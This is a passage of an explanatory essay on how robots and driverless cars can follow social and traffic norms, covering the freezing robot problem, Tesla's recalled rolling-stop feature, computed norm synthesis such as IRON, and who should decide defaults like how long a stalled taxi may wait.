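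Those cases are also the rarest in the data. A car that learned only from recorded driving might see thousands of slow vehicles with a gap beside them, and it would be right to pass nearly all of them. It might see only a handful of traffic breaks.

Models trained on text and images might help, because they have learned about many customs from written descriptions. In 2024, Daeun Song and colleagues used a vision-language model to suggest how a small wheeled robot should behave in the scene in front of it, and added these suggestions to the cost function of the robot's ordinary planner. This improved the average success rate by at least 27% in four real-world scenarios. Today's models are much stronger than the one they used, but four scenarios with a slow robot are still weak evidence for how the method would work on a freeway, where a car travels about 30 metres during each second that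 a model takes to answer.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots with cautious planners often fail in crowds because they avoid every place they predict a person might go. In a dense crowd, those places cover every way forward, so a robot stops or makes pointless detours even though a person could walk through easily. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem.

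Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction isn't enough. Suppose a robot tries to pass between two people walking side by side towards it, and the robot and each person are half a metre wide.

| Distance between the two people's centres (m) | What the robot predicts | Gap it expects (m) | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Exact paths | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1.6 | Paths uncertain by 0.4 m on either side | 0.3 | No |
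| 0.8 | Exact paths, if the robot were not there | 0.3 | No |
| 0.8 | Each person steps 0.2 m aside | 0.7 | Yes |

Better sensors and models would fix the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. There, the robot already has perfect information about what the people would do without it, but it does not predict that they will make room for it, as people normally do for one another.

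Trautman and Krause therefore predicted everyone's path together, with the robot as one of the walkers. Their method starts with a probability for each person's path, based on that person's movement so far. It multiplies these probabilities and then reduces the result for any combination of paths that come too close, using a factor like

1 − exp(−d²/0.5)

where d is the distance between two walkers at a given moment. At 1.5 metres the factor is about 0.99, so it hardly matters. At half a metre it is about 0.39, and it approaches zero as the walkers collide. Combinations in which everyone shifts slightly then become the most likely, and the robot follows its own part of one of them.

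They later tested the idea with Jeremy Ma and Richard Murray in 488 runs of a real robot in a busy university cafeteria, reported in 2015. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version, which performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. Excessive caution therefore did not make the robot safer in this setting, perhaps because people find it hard to predict a robot that stops and dodges.

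The method depends on people making room. Someone looking at a phone may not, and a blind person or a small child may be unable to. A slow robot can allow for this by entering a gap only at a speed from which it can still stop, so it has a verified fallback if people do not cooperate. A car merging at 100 km/h has less margin for error.

Predicting people's responses also lets a machine influence their behaviour. In simulations that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016, a car with a model of a human driver's responses moved in front of the driver's car to make it slow down. At an intersection, it edged backwards to encourage the driver to go first. The same calculation produced both the pushy move and the courteous one, so designers who use such models need a separate limit on how much the machine may inconvenience people to achieve its goal.

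### Who should make way for a cart?

Golchoubian and colleagues surveyed 116 people aged 18 to 74 in the United States and Canada about this kind of negotiation, using sketches of a driverless golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. About half imagined themselves as pedestrians and the rest as passengers. The survey covered nine situations, including passing, overtaking and crossing, and described a cart with a top speed of 9.5 miles an hour.

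In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, with other people to the left and traffic pylons to the right. Participants who imagined being the pedestrian mostly chose to move right and let the cart through. Many disliked having it behind them or feared that it would hit them. Participants who imagined being passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian. Their most common reason was safety, mentioned 22 times. Another reason, mentioned 11 times, was that a cart should not rely on people getting out of its way.

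Both groups were being considerate, but their answers leave a designer with a problem. A cart that stays behind a pedestrian makes them anxious enough to step aside without being asked, even though staying behind seems like the modest default. The cart could stay further back or politely ask to pass. Golchoubian and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot said "excuse me" and asked to come through when its path was blocked.

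Participants also applied road rules indoors. When everyone in a corridor walked in the same direction, those in the pedestrian role preferred the cart to keep left, and the most common reason they gave was that faster vehicles overtake on the left. Passengers had no clear preference between left and right, but both groups disliked the middle. Designers can use this, because a cart that follows a familiar traffic rule is easier to predict, even where the rule has no legal force.

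The evidence is limited because participants judged drawings, and people who say they would step aside may act differently when a real cart is behind them. All the participants also lived in countries that drive on the right.

### Should a machine copy common but unlawful habits?

A machine that learns from recorded driving can pick up unlawful habits along with the good ones, such as rolling slowly through stop signs.

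Tesla once deliberately programmed such a habit, the rolling stop, into its software. Some cars with its "Full Self-Driving" test software could pass through an all-way stop without halting, at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The feature worked only if visibility was good, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and all the roads had speed limits of 30 miles an hour or less. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the feature off. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the feature.

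There was a case for the feature. At 5.6 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 0.8 metres, so a full halt adds little safety if nobody is there. The feature also applied stricter conditions than most human drivers do.

But the argument for rolling through a stop sign assumes that the software has detected everyone, and a full stop helps most when it has missed someone. Stopping gives the sensors more time and shows a person at the kerb that the car is giving way. Others can also treat one driver's rolling stop as a lapse, whereas a software setting repeats it at every suitable junction in the country.

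However, experts do not always favour strict legality. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, discussed a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting in 20 minutes. The trip would take 40 minutes if the car stayed behind the cyclist all the way.

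The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons that a car should take into account. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule, depending on the context. They also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance, but disagreed more about how much these mattered. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may depart from the law within limits when strict compliance would undermine more important values and the departure is properly justified.

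That principle needs a test for what counts as a justification, and one possibility is to ask who benefits. Crossing an empty lane to give a cyclist more room protects the cyclist as well as saving time, so it may pass if the car can see far enough ahead. Matching the speed of surrounding traffic while merging can make the drivers behind safer. A rolling stop mostly saves the passenger a few seconds while putting pedestrians at risk, so Tesla's rolling-stop feature fails. Habitual speeding on an open road would also fail, even if everyone does it.

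The researchers found the 18 experts through contacts and referrals, and 17 of the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. When interviewed, the experts gave reasons but did not give a number for how long a car should wait.

Companies now have a stronger reason to obey the law in California. Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that rules approved in April 2026 let police cite a company when its driverless car commits a moving violation. Potter found no report of a citation for the attempt to pass the traffic break.

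A vehicle can be cited for a learned habit as well as a programmed one, which matters because learned habits are harder to find. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop were explicit, so a regulator could read them and object. A planner trained on recordings might learn the same behaviour without any line of code for a regulator to inspect. Developers can first run a rule checker over the recordings and remove the unlawful examples, but they then have to decide which customs they are willing to lose.

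### Customs that change from place to place

A robot that is polite in one country may be rude in another. In a 2017 study, Agnieszka Sorokowska and colleagues asked nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries how close a stranger should stand. The average ranged from about 75 centimetres in Argentina to almost 140 in Romania. A robot with a single personal-space setting would seem cold in Argentina or intrusive in Romania.

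Differences in rule-breaking affect safety more directly. In 2017, Marie Pelé and colleagues reported that about 42% of the pedestrians they observed in Strasbourg crossed on red, compared with about 2% in Nagoya. A car trained in Nagoya would be badly prepared for Strasbourg, while one trained in Strasbourg might slow down in Nagoya for people who don't intend to step into the road.

Customs also vary within a country. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first oncoming car turn left as the light changes to green, although the law gives priority to traffic going straight. A driverless car there does not need to take such a turn, but it should expect others to. Designers can often use local habits to predict what other people will do and a stricter standard to choose the car's own actions.

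The separation is less useful when the car has to take part in the custom, as at a traffic break. Developers can give each city its own settings, but somebody first has to find out what the local customs are. Hogan worked out an unfamiliar one from the patrol car's movements. The other drivers on Interstate 280 also offered a clue, since a line of cars was waiting behind an opening that none of them used. An automated car that sees this could hold back until it can explain the queue. This default would cause little delay in most traffic jams. It would fail on an empty road at night, when the Waymo might be the only car behind the officer.

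## Can norms be computed instead of written by hand?

Designers can draw on traffic codes and local customs for norms that people already follow, but a new warehouse full of robots may have none. Researchers in norm synthesis use a computer to find norms, either by searching a description of what the machines can do or by monitoring where they get in one another's way.

### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) consider how to run many robots in one building. A single programmer could plan every movement, but would have to reprogram the robots whenever someone added another. The robots could instead negotiate each time their paths crossed, but that might leave them little time for anything else. A convention such as keeping to the right, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call a social law, prevents head-on collisions without a central planner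 or negotiation.

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in any state where condition φ holds. The designer also chooses "focal" states, such as a robot's possible destinations. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, a robot has a lawful plan that takes it from the first to the second, no matter what the other robots lawfully do.

A law can fail this test by being too loose or too strict. In a corridor two robots wide, a robot with no law to follow may meet another head-on and never get through. A law that forbids all movement prevents collisions but also keeps every robot from reaching its destination. A law that requires robots to keep to the right passes the test.

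Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or reporting that none exists, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a robot's journey. Each clause of the puzzle becomes one step, which the robot can take only with an action that matches part of the clause, and only if the law forbids the opposite action. A law that gets the robot to the end therefore also solves the puzzle.

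The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work. The problem is also easy in some cases, such as when a robot's state splits into a few separate components, like its location and the position of its arm, and only a handful of laws affect each component. Richer laws need not be harder to find. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows conditions written in a logic that can express what groups of agents can bring about, and the problem remains NP-complete.

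Shoham and Tennenholtz also wrote some laws by hand for robots on a square grid. Under the first, every robot follows the same winding route through all the cells. The robots can't collide, but on a 20 by 20 grid a robot needs 399 moves to reach the cell just behind it. The second law adds a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original one. Robots go through its junctions in order of arrival, and when two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. If an n by n grid has few robots for its size, a robot can always finish a trip in about 3n steps when the same trip would take n steps on an empty grid.

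Several useful laws may exist for the same robots. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) proposed minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among them. Neither criterion determines whether robots on columns or rows should go first.

### Before deployment or at run time

Computing a law in advance requires a description of every state the system can reach. This is realistic for a warehouse with one owner. On a street, new kinds of vehicle appear and manufacturers change the software, so a law computed last year may no longer fit.

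The early theory also assumes that every agent obeys the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked what would happen if some agents did not, but left the question for later work. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different designers build the agents, some of them may consider a given law irrational.

Run-time synthesis creates norms while the system is operating. In one version, the agents develop norms by learning from their encounters, but this works only if all of them are able and willing to take part. In another, an outside observer watches the agents and issues norms to them. In *Decentralised Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin (2020) proposes an approach between these two, in which several dedicated agents create norms when the others request them.

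### How IRON makes a norm

In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis machine), an outside observer. It starts with no norms, then repeatedly detects conflicts, creates norms, measures them and revises them.

In *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, Morales (2015) works through the first steps for two cars at a tiny junction. Car A drives east and car B drives north. Each can see only the cells to its left, in front and to its right. Both enter the middle cell and collide.

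1. **Detect the conflict.** The software compares the collision with the moment just before it.
2. **Choose a cause.** It assumes that the last action of one of the cars caused the collision. A simple version picks the car at random.
3. **Forbid the action in that context.** Suppose it picks car A, which had B on its right and nothing to its left or in front. The new norm forbids any car with the same view to go, so cars must give way to the right.

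If the software had picked car B, which had A on its left, the norm would have been to give way to the left. Either norm would have prevented the collision.

A new norm is only a guess, so IRON measures how it performs. Effectiveness depends on what happens when cars obey the norm, and necessity on what happens when they break it:

effectiveness reward = obeyed safely / (obeyed safely + 5 × obeyed but collided)

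necessity reward = 2 × broken and collided / (2 × broken and collided + broken safely)

The experiments weighted collisions by 5 for effectiveness and by 2 for necessity. Suppose cars obey a norm 40 times and collide in 2 of those cases, perhaps because another car broke a rule. The effectiveness reward is then 38/(38 + 10), or about 0.79. If cars break the norm 10 times and collide in 6 of those cases, the necessity reward is 12/(12 + 4), or 0.75.

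IRON then blends each reward into a running score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

With an old score of 0.5 and α set to 0.2, effectiveness rises to about 0.56 and necessity to 0.55. When α is small, one unlucky moment can't lower a good norm's score by much.

IRON can measure how necessary a norm is only when someone disobeys it. If every car always gave way, the norm's necessity score would never change, and IRON could not distinguish a necessary norm from an unnecessary one.

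In the last step, IRON revises the set of norms. It drops a norm if either score stays very low over a long period, and merges similar norms if they all do well. *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, a fuller account of the system by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, gives an example in which a car has another car in front of it. Three norms require it to give way to emergency vehicles on its left, one each for ambulances, police cars and fire engines. IRON replaces them with a single norm about emergency vehicles, but only after it has evidence for all three. If the general norm later performs badly, IRON splits it again and keeps the parts that work.

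### What happened at the simulated junction

The experiments used two crossing roads on a grid of about 20 by 20 cells. Three cars entered at every time step, so nearly half the road cells were full and collisions were frequent. The software could represent 216 norms, which can be combined into more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets. Each car broke the norms at random with a fixed probability.

In one run from the fuller account, cars ignored the norms 30% of the time. The first collision came at step 13, and by step 1,375 IRON had tried 41 norms and settled on five.

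| A car must not go if it sees | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A car on its left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cars on its left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cars in front and on its right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Cars in front and on its right, both heading left | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A car in front heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The first norm is to give way to the left, the opposite of the norm in the two-car example. The last is a crude rule about following distance. Its necessity is low because the car in front rarely stops, so drivers who follow too closely usually don't crash. Morales and colleagues kept such norms by setting the threshold for dropping them at only 0.2. They advise a higher threshold for users who want a very short list and will tolerate occasional conflicts. On a road, choosing that threshold would mean deciding how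 many crashes to accept in exchange for fewer rules.

In the 2013 experiments, Morales and colleagues also compared IRON's norms with traffic lights that gave a green light to one lane at a time. Both prevented collisions as long as cars complied. A trip that would take 19 steps without stops took about 27 under the norms and 46 under the lights. The choice of lights favoured IRON, because lights that let opposite lanes go together would probably have done better.

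IRON also worked when cars often broke the norms. In the 2013 tests, it reached a stable set of norms in every run as long as cars broke no more than half the norms that applied to them. In the later tests, it fully succeeded only up to a rate of 40%, and from 80% the system failed. Its predecessor, BASE, reached a stable set in only 72% of runs when cars broke the norms 30% of the time, and in none at higher rates.

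When Morales and colleagues judged whether the norms had settled, they left out any collision in which a car had just broken a norm, so these figures are not crash rates. A stable set of norms prevents collisions among cars that obey it, but at 40% disobedience there could still be many collisions at the junction. The result shows that IRON can learn sensible norms even when many cars break them, but it doesn't show that the norms make such traffic safe.

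The 100 runs at each of the lower rates of disobedience also produced about 20 different sets of norms. The road and the goal were the same in every run, so the goal did not determine the norms.

### Shorter lists and norms worth keeping

Morales's dissertation describes three successors to IRON. SIMON also searches for short lists of norms, but it generalises from less evidence and reverses generalisations that prove too broad. LION searches for norms that prevent conflicts while leaving agents as much freedom as possible. DESMON lets the user set how much evidence the software needs before it adopts a norm.

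None of these systems addresses why a self-interested agent would comply with its norms. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) looks for norms that rational agents would choose to follow. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which a norm is stable if agents who deviate from it do worse than those who follow it.

Giving way to the left passes this test easily. If everyone else does it, a driver who refuses saves a few seconds but risks a crash whenever another car takes its turn. Giving way to the right is stable for the same reason, so stability does not decide between them. Requiring stability also favours people who can do damage. A driver has a much stronger selfish reason to give way to a lorry than to a pedestrian, so a norm that protects pedestrians may need to be enforced with fines.

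### Adding values to the objective

Some researchers give the software information about more than collisions. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) choose among candidate norms based on how much each norm promotes certain moral values and how a society ranks those values. They express the choice as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

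A simplified example with invented scores shows how the preferences are used in the computation. At a junction between a main road and a side street, one norm makes cars on the side street wait, and another lets cars through in order of arrival.

| Norm | Traffic flow | Fairness | Total if flow counts three times as much | Total if flow counts twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street waits | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
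| Order of arrival | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

A computer can find the best norm for any given set of weights, which would be helpful with thousands of candidate norms. But someone has to choose the weights first, and in this case a modest change in them reverses the answer.

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) work with norms that contain adjustable numbers, such as a speed limit. They measure how well a set of norms promotes a value, and use Shapley values to divide the credit among the norms. A norm's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the norms.

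Suppose a priority rule alone raises a safety score by 0.5, a lower speed limit alone raises it by 0.3, and both together raise it by 0.6. The priority rule adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The speed limit's is 0.2. The same calculation for fairness might give the priority rule a negative value, in which case a designer could reconsider that rule. Montes and Sierra demonstrate the method on a toy system, so it is not yet clear how well it works when people disagree about how to measure a value such as fairness.

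### Revising old norms and proposing new ones

Most streets already have rules, so improving them may be more useful than starting from nothing. In 2022, Davide Dell'Anna and colleagues described a method that revises prohibitions using records of how a system has behaved. Each prohibition applies from when a condition is met until a deadline. For example, a speed limit might begin when a car enters a school street and end when it leaves. The records are sorted by whether the behaviour served the system's objectives, and the software revises the prohibition to separate the two groups more accurately.

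For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h might catch only 10 of 40 trips that ended in emergency braking. A limit of 40 km/h might catch 32 of them, along with 15 harmless trips. Someone then has to decide whether the lower limit is justified. In an urban traffic simulator, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals. The method needs a record of bad outcomes but not a theory of what caused them, so it may forbid something that only tends to accompany the real cause.

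Language models can propose norms in ordinary words, so these norms are not limited to describing three cells, as IRON's are. In 2024, Siyue Ren and colleagues placed agents run by language models in a simulated town. Some agents created norms and spread them in conversation, and the others judged whether to accept them. The agents established shared norms, and conflicts among the agents declined.

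In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language-model agents meet in pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something. Whole populations settled on a shared name without central direction. But they settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. Testing one car's software for bias might therefore miss a bias that appears only when many copies interact. Both studies used models much less capable than today's, and neither involved traffic.

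### From the grid to the street

The method should transfer best to places that resemble the grid, such as a warehouse, where the owner can make every robot follow the norms and can describe the building completely. The robots on the columns can also always go first, because the owner doesn't have to treat robots fairly.

On a street, people do mind having to wait. Suppose 600 cars an hour drive east through a junction and 100 drive north. Sixty times an hour, an eastbound and a northbound car arrive at the same time, and one of them has to wait four seconds. The northbound car is on the eastbound car's right.

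| Convention | Total waiting (seconds an hour) | Average per eastbound car (seconds) | Average per northbound car (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 240 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Give way to the left | 240 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Order of arrival, with each side first half the time | 240 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Counting only collisions and total delay gives software no basis for preferring any of these. If the software picks which car to blame at random, chance may decide who waits every morning. Over a city, the burden evens out for taxis, which approach junctions from all sides, but less so for a commuter who takes the same side street every day. A designer can add the distribution of waiting to the objective, as value-guided synthesis allows, but must first notice that it matters.

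A fleet that had learned to give way to the left would be dangerous among human drivers in a German city, where the law gives priority to traffic from the right. IRON can start from existing norms instead of an empty set, which would help, but it could still replace a good rule with one that worked better only in the simulator.

The simulations also leave out most of what makes driverless cars unpopular. The junction had no pedestrians, and every car moved at the same speed. Morales and colleagues suggest adding pedestrians and varying the speeds. They also want IRON to consider traffic jams, but note that this goal conflicts with preventing collisions, because cars must stop to avoid a collision and move to clear a jam.

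Adding detail to norms makes them take much longer to compute. IRON's norms describe three cells with six possible entries each, which gives the 216 norms. If the entries also covered cyclists and pedestrians heading in four directions, each cell would have 14 possible entries, and a car that watched eight cells would have about 1.5 billion possible norms. IRON's computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible norms. Language models might make it unnecessary to search through them all by suggesting a few promising candidates to test.

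A harder problem is that IRON looks for the cause of a conflict one time step earlier, among the agents involved in it. This works for a collision between two cars, but not for the jams during San Francisco's blackout, which no single car's last move caused.

IRON needs collisions to create norms and disobedience to test whether those norms are necessary. No city would allow this kind of learning on its streets, so it would have to take place in a simulator or use near misses, which somebody would have to define.

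Even so, computed norms are easier to inspect than habits learned from recorded driving, since five short rules fit on a page. People can therefore use synthesis to draft rules and find gaps in them, and can reject a bad draft before any car follows it.

People can also define what counts as a conflict. Morales and colleagues applied IRON to a simulated online community, where it treated many complaints about a post as a conflict and created norms against similar posts. A city could in principle do the same with complaints about stopped taxis, but the resulting norms would depend on who complains. In the survey about driverless carts, many people said they would step aside for a cart that made them nervous. Software that counts collisions or complaints would record that encounter as a success.

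## Can expertise alone settle which defaults are acceptable?

Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a traffic lane because its software cannot determine whether the way ahead is clear. Driving on would probably be fine but would put the passenger at a small risk. Waiting for a remote assistant avoids that risk but holds up the traffic behind. Engineers can estimate the risk and the delay, but it is less clear that they can determine how long the taxi should be allowed to wait.

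In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that experts cannot settle such questions alone. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where an answer exists but the designer has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or agreement exists yet. For example, a robot's developers may not know which side of the corridor people in a hospital keep to, but they can find out by observing them. When no standard exists, the people affected have to work one out, because better mathematics cannot supply it.

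An earlier version of the paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos and got false matches, 40% of them for people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a risky task. Both sides could accept the test results and still disagree about safety, because Amazon judged the software against its specification and the ACLU judged it by what it could do to the public.

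### What makes a wait too long?

"Too long" is vague in the same way as "heap". If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. Dobbe and colleagues describe three philosophical accounts of vague boundaries and link each to a way of consulting people.

| Account | What it implies about the taxi | Feedback that its followers favour |
|---|---|---|
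| Epistemicism | The wait becomes too long at an exact second, though nobody knows which | Learning people's preferences, mainly from their behaviour |
| Semantic indeterminism | "Too long" means whatever a community agrees it means, so two cities can differ without either being wrong | Checking whether outcomes are fair to different groups |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing in the world determines the boundary, and no scheme can rank everyone's values | Letting people refuse the system |

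They find all three approaches incomplete. Behaviour can be a poor guide to preferences, since a driver stuck behind the taxi waits whether or not they mind. Relying on a community's definition leaves designers or residents to settle disagreements within the community. Refusal can stop a bad system but leaves open what to build instead.

Some arithmetic shows how far experts could get with the taxi. If q cars a minute arrive behind it and s cars a minute can leave once the lane clears, a wait of T minutes causes a total delay of

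½qT² × s/(s − q)

With 10 cars arriving and 30 able to leave each minute, and one person in each car, the delays are as follows.

| Taxi waits (minutes) | Total delay to others (hours) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 50 |

Suppose driving on at once carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury to the passenger, and waiting removes it. If a serious injury is as bad as 100,000 hours of delay, or about 11 years, the risk is as bad as delaying other people by one hour in total, and the taxi may wait just under 3 minutes. If an injury is ten times as bad, the taxi may wait about 9 minutes. The total delay to other people grows with the square of the wait, so people who differ tenfold on how bad an injury is differ only about threefold on how long the taxi may wait. A 20-minute wait would make sense only if an injury were as bad as 570 years of delay, which few people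 would accept.

Expertise therefore rules out the worst defaults, but it leaves a choice between roughly 3 and 9 minutes. Transport departments already put money values on injuries and travel time, and an economist might use these to weigh one against the other and choose a default. But governments use those values to compare public projects, for which officials answer to voters. A company would need a further argument to justify using the same values to take up strangers' time in order to protect its customer.

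### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility beyond the usual three of better, worse or equally good. Options on a par are similar in overall value but very different in kind, and "it may matter very much which you choose" even though neither is better.

A small improvement can help distinguish parity from equality. Suppose the 3-minute and 9-minute limits seem equally acceptable. If they were equal, shortening the longer limit by five seconds would make it the better option. Most people who were torn before would probably still be torn, which suggests that the limits were never equal. An epistemicist can answer that people cannot judge value to the nearest five seconds. The test does not refute this, so in practice it makes sense to gather the obtainable evidence before declaring two options on a par.

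According to Chang, someone facing such options can create a new reason by committing to one of them. A person choosing between two careers, for instance, can decide to be the kind of person who takes the riskier one. Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's theory from individuals to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. A company that commits to the 9-minute limit also commits the drivers in the queue to it.

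### Where affected people could have a say

Dobbe and colleagues identify four points in development where designers face such choices and need feedback. The last column applies them to the taxi.

| Point in development | Tension | Blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the system is for | Including enough people, but still reaching a decision | Passengers, bus users and fire crews all have a stake, but the software needs one limit |
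| Choosing what the software represents | Leaving out something important, or representing it badly | Software that ignores the queue cannot weigh it, but finding out who is in a hurry would invade people's privacy |
| Optimising and testing | Meeting the specification, but also working in real conditions | Each taxi may keep to its limit while fifty of them together jam a district |
| Putting the system into use | Exit (leaving) or voice (objecting) | The passenger can switch to another company, but the drivers behind cannot leave the queue and so need a way to object |

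Dobbe and colleagues particularly emphasize dissent, an idea they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Dissent challenges the basis of an agreement, so designers cannot get it by collecting more of the data they already have. In Phoenix, some residents complained that Waymo had never asked whether they wanted to be part of its "beta test", a complaint that a form for rating rides would not capture. If people still object after discussion, Dobbe and colleagues want designers to keep the option of not building the system.

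The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not test whether it produces better defaults. The framework also has no rule for ending a discussion or deciding whose objection counts, and a developer who fully accepted it would still have to decide how many minutes to set.

### Does measured safety matter most?

Someone who cares mainly about deaths and injuries may find a dispute over a few minutes in traffic badly out of proportion. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer involving any reported injury (about 183 instead of 1,024). If debates about defaults slow the spread of such cars, people will get hurt in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation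 study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

The comparison uses crash reports that Waymo must send to NHTSA, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

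An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall, 76% below it in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

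This is strong evidence that Waymo's defaults, taken together, cause far fewer injuries than human driving in these cities. The figures also cover some of the danger of stopping, because they include crashes in which someone hits a stationary Waymo. Rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

As with the traffic breaks, the overall record is much weaker evidence about any single default. Suppose a longer waiting limit caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles. That would add about 27 crashes to the 183, and the cars would still have 79% fewer than human drivers. Waymo's comparison also does not measure delay, so it cannot show how much time the people behind its stopped cars have lost.

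Someone also has to choose the standard of comparison. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and a regulator could instead require a car to match an attentive driver. Waymo itself says these results do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". Before releasing new software, it claims in its safety case that they are.

### What engineering standards can decide

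Standards record the experience of many specialists in a form that everyone can inspect. Engineers from rival companies, universities and public bodies argue over the wording, and later editions can correct mistakes. Specialists are better placed than residents to decide how quickly a backup computer should take over. Standards may also help clarify vague legal terms. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Henry Prakken that industry standards could help define what is "reasonable" for an automated vehicle.

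Experts agree on much, including how to describe a fallback, measure a robot's force and compare crash rates fairly. But a technical number can rest on an unstated choice about who bears a burden. The pain experiments in Mainz, for instance, could not show how many workers a robot should be allowed to hurt, so a committee had to decide.

Other standards, such as IEEE 2846, do not set the numbers. Dobbe and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which relied on harmonised standards but left some technical solutions to companies' "discretion". They do not see how such standards could reconcile the needs of different users in each setting.

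A committee could write a 3-minute waiting limit into a standard for driverless taxis. This would make the taxis more predictable and stop companies from competing to wait longer. The committee would still need a reason to prefer 3 minutes to 9, and it would be unlikely to include bus passengers.

### Has the law already answered the question?

D'Amato and colleagues think that it largely has. They regard driving as a social contract that legislators and courts have refined over time to balance safety and mobility. The public has in effect already been heard, and engineers need only translate the result, without new laws or "endless philosophical debate". Their principles for automated vehicles are roughly these:

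1. The vehicle owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may break a traffic rule only when this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision.
3. Otherwise, it obeys every explicit rule.
4. Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that help it or others to keep moving, unless the risk is unreasonable.

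If a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop in time, the car crosses the double yellow line when the opposite lane is empty. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger people who had no part in the conflict.

The legal defence of necessity supports breaking the rule in the first case. In Florida, it applies only when the danger is real and imminent, there is no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. A California appeal judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

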